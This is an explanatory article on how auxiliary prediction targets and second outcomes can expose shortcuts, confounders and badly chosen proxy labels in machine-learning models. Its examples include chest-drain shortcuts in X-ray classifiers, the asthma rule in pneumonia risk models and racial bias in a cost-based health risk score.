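# Extra prediction targets as a test for shortcuts and confounders that a single objective hides

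## Why one training target can hide how a model works

Developers usually train a machine-learning model to optimize a single number, such as its average error in predicting a diagnosis. They then score the model on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. A high score means the model's answers match the labels, but it does not show which features of the input produced those answers. The features can be the wrong ones. For example, a pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had given them more intensive care.

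One proposed remedy is to have the model also predict something else, then look in the extra predictions for the reason behind the score. The technique comes from multitask learning, a branch of machine learning that dates from the 1990s. Researchers have since used versions of it in medical risk prediction, reinforcement learning (where a program learns from rewards) and the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training.

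### Encoders, heads and probes

Take a neural network that looks for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The collapsed lung is its main target. Most of the network is an encoder, which turns the image into a long list of numbers, the internal representation. A small output layer on top, the head, turns that list into a prediction. Developers can put a second head on the same encoder and train it to predict some further variable, an auxiliary target, such as the patient's age. Ruder (2017), in *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, traces this design to 1993. Training then lowers a weighted sum of errors:

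L_total = L_main + λ (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_K)

Here L_main is the error on the main target, L_1 to L_K are the errors on K auxiliary targets, and λ sets how much the auxiliary errors count. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training on one target. *Speech as a Multimodal Digital Phenotype for Multi-Task LLM-based Mental Health Prediction* (2025) uses the formula with two auxiliary targets, each with its own head, because mental-health conditions often occur together and signs of one can help predict another.

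Training each head also updates the shared encoder, so an auxiliary target can change the main prediction. It can improve that prediction when a feature is hard to learn from the main target but easy to learn from the auxiliary one, because once the encoder represents the feature, both heads can use it. An unrelated auxiliary target can also make the main prediction worse, which Ruder lists as negative transfer.

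A probe is a small prediction head added after training. Researchers freeze the encoder's parameters and fit the probe to its representation. If the probe predicts a variable well, the representation holds information about that variable. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, fitted 17 such probes at successive depths of a frozen medical image encoder, each predicting disease from the representation at that depth.

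### Three faults behind one good score

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when an incidental correlation no longer holds. This definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures of the same kind easily but did no better than chance when the positions changed. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each separated the training pictures, so testing on more pictures of that kind could not have shown which rule the network used. The article also describes a pneumonia detector that recognised each hospital by features such as a metal token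 on its scans and got much of its accuracy from the hospitals' different pneumonia rates.

A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate, although neither causes the other. For instance, a recent fall raises the chance of a broken hip and may also determine which department's scanner takes the image. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) measured how much a fracture detector relied on such associations. They reported its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with a fracture above a randomly chosen patient without one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.78 on ordinary test images. It fell to 0.67 when they paired each fracture with a fracture-free image from a similar patient, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched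 the pairs on hospital variables such as the scanner and the department. A second hip-fracture detector kept an AUC of 0.99 after matching, though the team had fewer variables to match on.

A model trained on a badly chosen proxy, such as medical costs in place of medical need, can be wrong for its purpose even if it has no flaw as a predictor. If it predicted cost perfectly, from sound evidence and in every hospital, it would still rank patients wrongly wherever cost and need differ. More testing against cost cannot expose this error, so the model has to be tested against a second outcome that is closer to need.

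These faults overlap, and papers often use their names loosely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, recommends keeping "confounder" for its causal meaning, because confounders are only one source of the correlations that shortcuts rely on. The distinction matters because a tester can expose a shortcut by finding cases where the correlation doesn't hold, even without knowing its source, but has to measure a confounder to adjust for it.

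### Two rules with the same score

A single score can hide a shortcut. In an invented set of 1,000 chest X-rays, half show a collapsed lung. A chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, appears in 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. One rule classifies a patient as sick whenever there is a drain. Another rule uses the appearance of the lung and is right 90% of the time, with or without a drain. Both rules are 90% accurate overall, so that score can't show which one a model has learned.

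| Patients | Images | Drain rule correct | Lung rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, with drain | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Sick, no drain | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Healthy, with drain | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Healthy, no drain | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both rules score 90% overall. On the 100 images that show only the drain or only the disease, the drain rule scores 0% and the lung rule 90%. Computing those last two figures requires a drain label for every image, which the main target does not provide.

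A model could also mix the two rules, using both signs and choosing between them with equal probability when they conflict. It would also average 90% overall, and it would get 45% on the 100 awkward images. But most networks are trained to minimise cross-entropy, an error measure that is high for confident mistakes and low for confident correct answers. A model that weighs both signs correctly has a cross-entropy of about 0.18, against 0.33 for one that uses the lung alone. So ordinary training would push a model to rely partly on the drain, without changing its accuracy.

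### Chest drains in real data

Chest drains cause this problem in practice. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on a public collection of X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled each collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was present. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed and treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

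*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern with different training data. Two data science students with no background in medical imaging labelled drains in CheXpert, another large public collection, and discarded any image they could not agree on. The team trained networks on up to 24,000 CheXpert images and tested each on 300 sick and 300 healthy patients, changing only which sick patients were included. With the largest training set, the AUC on CheXpert was 0.85 when every sick patient had a drain, 0.81 when half did and 0.77 when none did. On NIH images the figures were 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66.

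These gaps are much smaller than in the invented example, and an AUC of 0.77 without any drains means that the networks also learned a good deal from the lung. The gaps could also arise because doctors tend to put drains into larger collapses, which may be easier to see. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) provides better evidence on this point. Kina and Petersen built a CheXpert training set in which three quarters of the sick patients had a drain and three quarters of the healthy patients had none. They then tested separately on images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, and on images with only one of the two. A standard network had an AUC of 0.995 on the first group and 0.23 on the second. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the network usually ranked healthy patients with drains above sick patients without them, which subtle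 collapses alone would not produce. The exact values are somewhat uncertain, since there were only 100 test images and an imperfect automatic classifier supplied the drain labels.

Newer and larger models still have this problem. In the same experiment, two general-purpose medical image encoders, frozen and fitted with new heads, scored about 0.9 where drain and disease agreed and about 0.6 where they disagreed. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with written reports, and five of them did better on collapsed lungs with drains than on those without.

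### The argument for extra targets

In the drain studies, a variable outside the objective revealed something that the objective's own score had hidden. The general case for extra targets runs as follows:

1. Several rules fit the main target about equally well.
2. These rules differ in how they relate to some other variable.
3. Someone has named that variable and measured it.
4. What a head or probe reads off is what the main output depends on.

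Therefore, the extra target shows which rule the model learned. Each of the four premises can fail while the others hold, and the next sections test them against experiments.

The classic support for premise 1 is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data. Its simplest example is the standard model of an epidemic, in which infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a patient stays infectious. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate only this difference, not β or D separately. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well,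 but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak under the first and less than 5% under the second. Measuring D in patients would show which pair is right. The argument for extra targets is clearest in this example because we know which variable is missing and how it enters the equations.

Neural networks offer no such equations, but they have the same ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the same images. The team also found the kind of variation that premise 2 requires in copies of BERT, an early language model. These copies scored almost equally at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but differed widely in how strongly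 they associated occupations with gender. The correlation between their judgements and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and accuracy barely predicted which copies had the stronger association.

The same authors distinguish underspecification from cases where the incidental feature improves the score, so that the best-scoring model has to use it. The drain is such a case under cross-entropy. Premise 1 is then too generous, because the sound rule scores below the best model. An extra variable can still expose the shortcut, but retraining with another seed is unlikely to remove it.

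Premise 3 often cannot be taken for granted. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined an apparent sex difference in the detection of collapsed lungs on CheXpert. The difference was statistically significant on the ordinary test set, but not once men and women had drains equally often. An auditor with labels for sex but not for drains would have measured a real gap and blamed the wrong variable. Labels can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues visually inspected five NIH images without a collapsed lung and found drains in three that had been automatically labeled "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mislabeling is reason enough to distrust small differences between the groups, such as the AUCs of 0.84 with drains and 0.81 without that the same team measured.

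A network can carry information that its main output ignores. Sourget and colleagues could predict patients' sex and age from their models' representations, but they warn that this does not show that the models use either as a shortcut.

### Training signal, readout and yardstick

How much premise 4 matters depends on what the extra variable is for. It can be used as a training signal to improve the main prediction. Kokh (2026), in *Multi-Assay Antibody Developability Prediction with Shared Structure-Language Representations*, predicts eight laboratory measurements of antibodies, such as how readily they stick to unrelated proteins. Kokh trains a separate model for each measurement, with the other measurements as weighted auxiliary targets. The rank correlation between prediction and measurement rose by about 0.1 for two of the eight, on data where the measurements correlate and cover similar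 antibodies. The auxiliary labels are needed only during training, whereas an earlier method that Kokh describes used other measurements as inputs and so needed them for every new molecule. Such gains do not depend on premise 4, and they do not show which rule the model follows.

Researchers can also use an extra variable as a readout, taking the output of a head or probe as evidence of how the model reaches its main answer. This inference depends entirely on premise 4. If a probe finds the drain in the representation but the main head ignores it, researchers using the readout would wrongly conclude that the main answer relies on the drain.

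The NIH and CheXpert studies used drain labels to sort test images into groups, then compared the main output's errors across the groups. The networks were not trained on these labels, and no head or probe had to predict them. This method needs a well-chosen variable and good labels, but not premise 4, because it examines the main output directly. The strong evidence on chest drains therefore supports extra measurement more than extra prediction.

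## The pneumonia models: extra outputs that raised accuracy and missed the error

The pneumonia project behind the asthma error also tested extra outputs. In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. They had the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) had died. In *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell (1995) trained neural networks to rank the patients by risk of death.

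### Lab results as extra outputs

Each record held 30 measurements that a doctor would usually have before deciding on admission, such as age, sex and pulse. It also held 35 lab results, such as the white blood cell count, that usually arrive only after admission. The lab results would have been useful inputs, but a network that needed them could not help with the admission decision. Caruana and colleagues therefore made them extra outputs, training the network to predict both the lab results and the risk of death from the 30 early measurements.

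They ran ten trials of each method. In each trial they drew 2,000 patients at random, used 1,000 to train the network and 1,000 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the remaining 12,000 or so. They scored a network by the death rate among the patients it ranked safest. For example, if a network ranked 10,000 patients and 30 of the 2,000 it ranked safest died, its error rate for the safest fifth would be 1.5%.

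An ordinary network with one output, trained to output 0 for survivors and 1 for deaths, had an error rate of 1.40% in the safest tenth of patients and 4.21% in the safest half. A network that combined the paper's two new methods lowered these rates to 0.74% and 3.64%.

The other method, Rankprop, changes the main target instead of adding lab outputs. Training towards 0 and 1 gives all survivors the same target, even those who were close to death. Rankprop instead ranks the patients, placing every survivor below every patient who died and ordering the patients within each group by the network's current predictions. It then trains the network on these ranks and repeats the process. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) also gives results for Rankprop alone, so the two gains can be separated.

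| Patients ranked safest | Ordinary network | Rankprop | Rankprop with lab outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.40% | 0.83% | 0.74% |
| 20% | 1.90% | 1.44% | 1.27% |
| 30% | 2.52% | 2.10% | 1.97% |
| 40% | 3.40% | 2.89% | 2.69% |
| 50% | 4.21% | 3.86% | 3.64% |

Most of the improvement came from Rankprop. The safest tenth contained about 1,200 test patients, so the three rates in the top row correspond to roughly 17, 10 and 9 deaths. The lab outputs lowered the error rate at all five cut-offs, but the difference was statistically significant only at 30%, 40% and 50%. In the safest half, the lab outputs accounted for 0.22 of the 0.57 percentage points gained.

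### How extra outputs shape a shared hidden layer

The encoder in these networks was a single hidden layer of units, each computing a weighted combination of the inputs. During training, the correction to hidden unit j is proportional to a sum over all the outputs:

w_j1 e_1 + w_j2 e_2 + … + w_jK e_K

Here e_k is the error signal from output k, and w_jk is the weight from unit j to that output. With the lab outputs added, a unit also changes when the network gets a potassium level or a blood count wrong.

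This can help because death is a noisy signal, and two equally sick patients may have different outcomes partly by luck. If the severity of an infection affects both the risk of death and the white cell count, the count gives the network another noisy reading of severity. The network can then learn to represent severity from fewer patients. Extra outputs can also influence which hidden layer the network learns when several suit the main target equally well. In a test on artificial problems, Caruana found that a network trained on two targets usually learned the solution that served both.

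To check that the gains came from the information in the extra targets, Caruana shuffled those targets' values among the training cases, so a patient might have someone else's lab results. The advantage over a single output disappeared, which rules out explanations such as a benefit from added noise.

However, an extra output can raise accuracy without adding new facts about the patients. Caruana also gave the Rankprop network an output for death itself, trained on ordinary 0 and 1 targets, and the error rate in the safest tenth fell from 0.74% to 0.66%. In the 1997 article, he considers only accuracy. He sets aside whether people can understand the model and expects users to ignore the extra predictions.

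### The asthma rule

Another team on the project applied a rule learner, a program that produces if-then statements, to the same 14,199 patients (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). One of its rules predicted low risk for anyone under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

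Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the rule alarmed the researchers. Logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted inputs, had learned the same thing. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had too, although they could not read the networks to confirm it. They knew several ways to repair the asthma error, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they worried about similar errors they had not found. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. The researchers rejected the multitask networks for use on patients and chose logistic regression, because they could correct its asthma weight by hand.

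Giving up the multitask networks probably reduced accuracy only slightly. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe them as the project's most accurate models, but the networks' AUC on these records was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the same data, including a neural network with one output. The methods' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

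### An explanation without a test

Caruana, Lou and colleagues attribute the rule to treatment. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Treatment is a missing step between asthma and survival. It is not strictly a confounder, because it does not cause asthma.

On this account the models had learned a true pattern, so more test patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed it. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) derived a clinical risk score from the same 14,199 patients and validated it on 38,039 other inpatients. This validation was a demanding test of whether patterns recur, but a pattern created by treatment will recur wherever hospitals treat patients the same way.

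Whether the pattern is an error depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer forecasting deaths would want to include it. A hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would endanger patients with asthma.

There is little evidence for the intensive-care explanation. Caruana traces it to a project meeting, where doctors said the pattern was "probably" real and that patients with asthma were probably admitted at once, possibly to intensive care. They also suggested that people with asthma notice breathing trouble sooner and so see a doctor earlier. A third possibility is that doctors admitted patients with mild pneumonia if they had asthma and sent similar patients without asthma home. The asthma patients in the records would then have been healthier on average, even if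 hospital care made no difference.

Ambrosino and colleagues recognised the underlying problem in 1995. Their records covered only inpatients, so they had to assume that patients who did well in hospital would do equally well at home. They planned to check this on a second dataset that included outpatients and other health outcomes.

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used that second dataset, which covered 2,287 patients. Its main target was broader, a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. A patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care would therefore no longer count as a success. Of the 79 dire outcomes in the test set, 45 did not involve a death.

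Cooper and colleagues' multitask network also had the extra outputs needed to examine the asthma question. It predicted whether a patient was treated in hospital or at home, whether the patient received intensive care or close monitoring, the reason for any intensive care, the length of stay and the cost. Asthma was one of the inputs. But they used these outputs only to improve the main prediction. The network's AUC was 0.863, compared with 0.854 for a network with neither extra outputs nor Rankprop. The paper does not report what either network predicted for patients with asthma.

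It also kept the assumption about home treatment. The network would have sent 394 test patients home, 132 of whom had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how those 132 would have fared at home. They had the data to test whether patients with asthma received more intensive care, but the paper contains no such test.

### How treatment can reverse a risk

An invented example shows how the intensive-care explanation would work. Suppose that, without intensive care, pneumonia kills 20% of patients with asthma and 12% of other patients. Intensive care cuts each risk to a quarter. Doctors give it to 90% of patients with asthma and 10% of the others. For 1,000 patients in each group, the results are:

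| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | 45 of 900 (5%) | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| Deaths in ordinary care | 20 of 100 (20%) | 108 of 900 (12%) |
| All deaths | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) | 111 of 1,000 (11.1%) |

Patients with asthma die more often than other patients in both kinds of care but less often overall, because most of them get intensive care, which is more effective. A network trained only on deaths would correctly predict a death rate of 6.5% for patients with asthma and 11.1% for the others. If a hospital used those predictions to keep patients with asthma out of intensive care, deaths among them would rise from 65 to 200 per 1,000.

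If the model also predicted admission to intensive care, that output would be 90% for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. The model would then predict a lower risk of death for the patients whom doctors treated as most in danger. Anyone who compared the two outputs would see a contradiction that needed explaining before the hospital used the risk scores.

The comparison would not explain the contradiction, though. Both outputs would be unchanged if the true risks were 6.5% and 11.1% all along, intensive care made no difference, and doctors were too cautious about asthma. To tell these cases apart, researchers need death rates for each kind of care, as in the table. Even those can mislead in a real hospital, because doctors tend to send the sickest patients to intensive care.

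Merging the two targets would not solve this either. If any admission to intensive care counted as a bad outcome, 92% of patients with asthma and 20.8% of the others would have one. Asthma would look dangerous again, but the model would mostly be predicting doctors' decisions. Caruana, Lou and colleagues similarly object to relabelling every asthma patient as a death, because that would confuse receiving care with dying.

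### Why the lab results did not help

An extra target could have exposed the asthma error only if it recorded the care a patient received. Admission to intensive care is the obvious choice. If patients with asthma did better because they came in sooner, the useful target would have been the time between first symptoms and arrival. If they did better because doctors admitted milder cases among them, the records would have had to include the patients doctors sent home.

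The lab results described the illness, not the treatment. A white cell count does not show which ward a patient was in or how soon treatment began. The results therefore gave no direct way to tell whether asthma was harmless or was dangerous but well treated. They did not satisfy the second premise of the argument for extra targets, that the competing rules relate differently to the extra variable. At best, the network might have predicted low blood oxygen for patients it rated as safe, but this would have been a weak hint of the error, and the researchers were not using the lab predictions to look for one.

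Counting intensive-care admissions by asthma history would have revealed the contradiction without a neural network, but only someone who already suspected asthma would have thought to do it. An extra output could be more useful when nobody suspects a particular variable. Developers could select the patients with a low predicted risk of death and a high predicted chance of intensive care, then look for what they have in common.

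### Finding treatment effects in a readable model

Two later studies found signs of treatment in the same pneumonia records by using models that people can read. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_46(x_46) + ten terms for pairs of inputs

Each function f can be drawn as a graph of how one input raises or lowers the predicted risk. This time the 46 inputs included lab results. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read. On these data, a readable model did not have to be less accurate.

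The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the researchers had not noticed in the 1990s. Caruana, Lou and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Users can correct such a term without retraining the model, by setting it to zero or redrawing its graph, but recognising that the graph is wrong takes medical knowledge.

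In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for warning signs in the shapes of the graphs. Untreated risk should usually change smoothly as a blood measurement gets worse. If doctors start a treatment at a round number, the risk may suddenly jump or begin to fall there. In the pneumonia records, the risk of death jumped when systolic blood pressure dropped below 80. The risk was lower when creatinine was above 5 mg/dL, even though such levels indicate advanced kidney failure.

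The same analysis put the odds of death 20% lower for patients with asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. These inputs are yes or no, so they have no curve that could show a jump, and medical knowledge is still the only way to spot a problem with them.

Lengerich and colleagues then developed statistical tests to do this search. One checks whether a jump fits the recorded deaths better than a straight line across the same stretch. Another looks for points where a rising curve starts to fall. They applied these tests to three sets of intensive-care records collected from a single hospital system over about three decades.

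In the pneumonia records, the team had inferred treatment from the shape of the risk curves. In the newest intensive-care records, they could also model patients' chances of receiving particular treatments. The risk of death was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Treatment, the second target, supported the explanation that the risk curve had suggested. Lengerich and colleagues caution that establishing cause and effect would require prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time.

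## Checking a risk score against a second outcome

A model can predict its target perfectly and still be wrong about what its users care about. Suppose a health system has a few places on a programme for very sick patients and gives them to the patients with the highest predicted costs. It spends $2,000 a year per illness on patients in group A, but only $1,600 on patients in group B, who find it harder to get care. A patient in group A with four illnesses and a patient in group B with five each cost $8,000 a year. A perfect cost model gives them the same score, although the patient in group B is sicker.

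*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that this source of bias is distinct from the others researchers have described and harder to detect. A second outcome that measures need more directly can expose it.

### Comparing patients with equal scores

Let R be the score and Y the second outcome, such as a patient's number of illnesses. The test compares two averages:

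E[Y | R = r, group A] and E[Y | R = r, group B]

The check compares the average of the second outcome, Y, between two groups of patients with the same risk score, R = r. If a given score corresponds to the same level of need in both groups, the averages match at every r. In practice, testers sort patients into narrow bands of R and compare the groups within each band.

In the invented example, a patient's cost is the number of illnesses multiplied by s, the spending per illness. A perfect score equals the cost, so patients with score r have r / s illnesses on average. At every score, patients in group B therefore have 2,000 / 1,600 = 1.25 times as many illnesses as patients in the other group. That factor depends only on how much the health system spends per illness in each group, so a better cost model can't reduce it.

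A gap in Y could also come from a poor model. If the model underestimated costs in group B, patients there would again be sicker than their scores suggest. The tester can check this by repeating the comparison with cost in place of Y. If patients with equal scores have the same costs in both groups but different levels of illness, the gap comes from using cost as the target. Like the tests with drain labels, both comparisons use only the main output, so they need no extra head or probe.

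### A cost score used to measure need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) applied this test to a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical spending in the next. A large academic hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for a care programme, which offered help such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolment.

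The researchers had scores, costs and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with equal scores went on to have roughly equal costs, so the score passed the check against its own target, cost. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

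The same score failed the check against illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Lab results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

Differences in spending explain how both results can be true. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other barriers to care, such as transport, time off work and trust in doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to White doctors.

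To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% is a measure of the disparity more than a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve. The simulation ranked patients by illnesses recorded in the year the score was meant to predict, information that no model could have had in advance. It also added only Black patients from below the cut-off, leaving out any equally sick White patients there.

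### Training on other labels

A more realistic estimate comes from an experiment that varied the label, the recorded variable that a model learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the same inputs, again without race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. For each model, they took the 3% of patients with the highest scores in a held-out third of the data and measured those patients' share of each outcome.

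| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training on illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the share stayed far below 46.5%. Training on avoidable cost gave a share between the two. Avoidable cost still measures spending, but it covers emergency visits and hospital stays, which Black patients had more of than White patients. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits.

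Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models as performing similarly on all the outcomes, so a developer comparing overall accuracy might have thought the choice of label unimportant. That description understates the difference in the column for chronic conditions, where 14.8% is about two fifths more than 10.5%. Even so, the column does not show which patients the cost model missed. To see that, a developer would need the patients' race as well as the second outcome.

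Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those actually enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that kept the observed enrollment rate in each band of the score but chose patients within the band at random. When the simulation instead chose the patients with the most predicted illnesses in each band, the share rose to 26.9%. This second prediction distinguished patients whom the cost score had placed in the same band, and using it didn't require knowing how the cost model worked.

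The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients with commercial insurance. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced cost as the prediction target with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

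Some of that reduction was predictable, because the new label included health and the measure of bias counted illnesses. Once a second outcome becomes part of the target, it is no longer an independent check on the model. An auditor of the new score would need another measure, such as the blood tests, to check whether patients with equal scores are equally sick.

### Several reasonable targets

Each of the three labels had arguments in its favour. The programme existed partly to save money, and it seemed plausible that the most expensive patients had the most to gain. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that such programmes don't cut costs overall. They say the programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations, and increase spending on some kinds of care, including primary care. Their argument supports using avoidable cost or illness as the label instead of total cost, but it doesn't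 show which of the two is better.

Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, measure how much such a choice matters for individual patients. They combine the predictions for several targets into one score:

combined score = α_1 ŷ_1 + α_2 ŷ_2 + … + α_K ŷ_K

Here ŷ_k is the prediction for target k, put on a common scale, and the weights α_k are zero or more and add up to 1. Giving one target all the weight reproduces the model trained on that target alone. For a programme with a fixed number of places, the method then finds the patients whose selection depends on the weights.

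Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a score of this kind to allocate housing to homeless people. The score adds the predicted chances that a person will need inpatient mental health care, be booked into jail, or make at least four emergency visits in the next year.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied the method to a public dataset that imitates the hospital's records. Changing the weights on total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness could change the decision for nearly 5% of patients. When they kept a single target and compared only models that predicted it almost as well as the best one, the decision could change for slightly over 2% of patients for total cost and just over 1% for chronic illness. In this example, the choice of target could change more decisions than the choice among good models of one target. Developers who only retrain a cost model with different settings would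 miss most of these possible changes.

The same calculation identifies patients whom every set of weights selects. When the programme took the riskiest 10%, these patients filled more than half of its places. Watson-Daniels and colleagues regard these decisions as well justified because no choice of weights would reverse them. But that justification depends on which targets are included. If patients in one group have trouble seeing a doctor, they may have low recorded costs and few recorded illnesses, and every weighting could leave them out.

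The team also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients. These were 0.05 on total cost, 0 on avoidable cost and 0.95 on chronic illness, which is close to using illness alone. The search shows how much a developer could change the make-up of the programme while still predicting outcomes that matter. It doesn't show which weights are right, because it maximises one group's share regardless of who needs the places.

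None of the three targets measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the patients who would benefit most requires estimating the programme's effect on each person. Health systems avoid this difficult problem by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. Comparing E[Y | R, group] across groups relies on the same assumption when Y is the number of illnesses.

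### When seeking care looks like a cause of stroke

In the cost study, the researchers knew which groups to compare. A second outcome can also help check individual inputs. Suppose a model trained on hospital records predicts a higher risk of stroke for patients who have been screened for colon cancer.

A record of colon cancer screening can predict a stroke diagnosis even though screening does not cause strokes. This is probably because people who go to the doctor more readily are more likely to have a screening test on record and, if they have a stroke, more likely to have it diagnosed. *Lost in Thought* (2017), a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explains why a stroke algorithm would learn this pattern. Before a stroke is recorded, the patient has to decide to seek care, a doctor has to decide to order a test, and someone has to decide to call the result a stroke. The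 algorithm would predict these decisions instead of the loss of blood supply to the brain.

Ignoring false diagnoses, the chance of a recorded stroke for a patient with characteristics x is a product:

P(recorded stroke | x) = P(stroke | x) × P(patient seeks care | stroke, x) × P(doctor diagnoses it | stroke, patient seeks care, x)

An input can raise the prediction through any of the three factors, and only the first concerns the illness. Suppose 200 in every 10,000 people have a stroke, whether or not they go for screening. If hospitals record 90% of the strokes among people who get screened and 60% among the others, the records will contain 180 strokes per 10,000 screened people and 120 per 10,000 unscreened people. A model trained on those records would rate the screened patients' risk as 50% higher. Held-out records from the same hospitals would show the same difference, so testing the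 model on them would not reveal the error.

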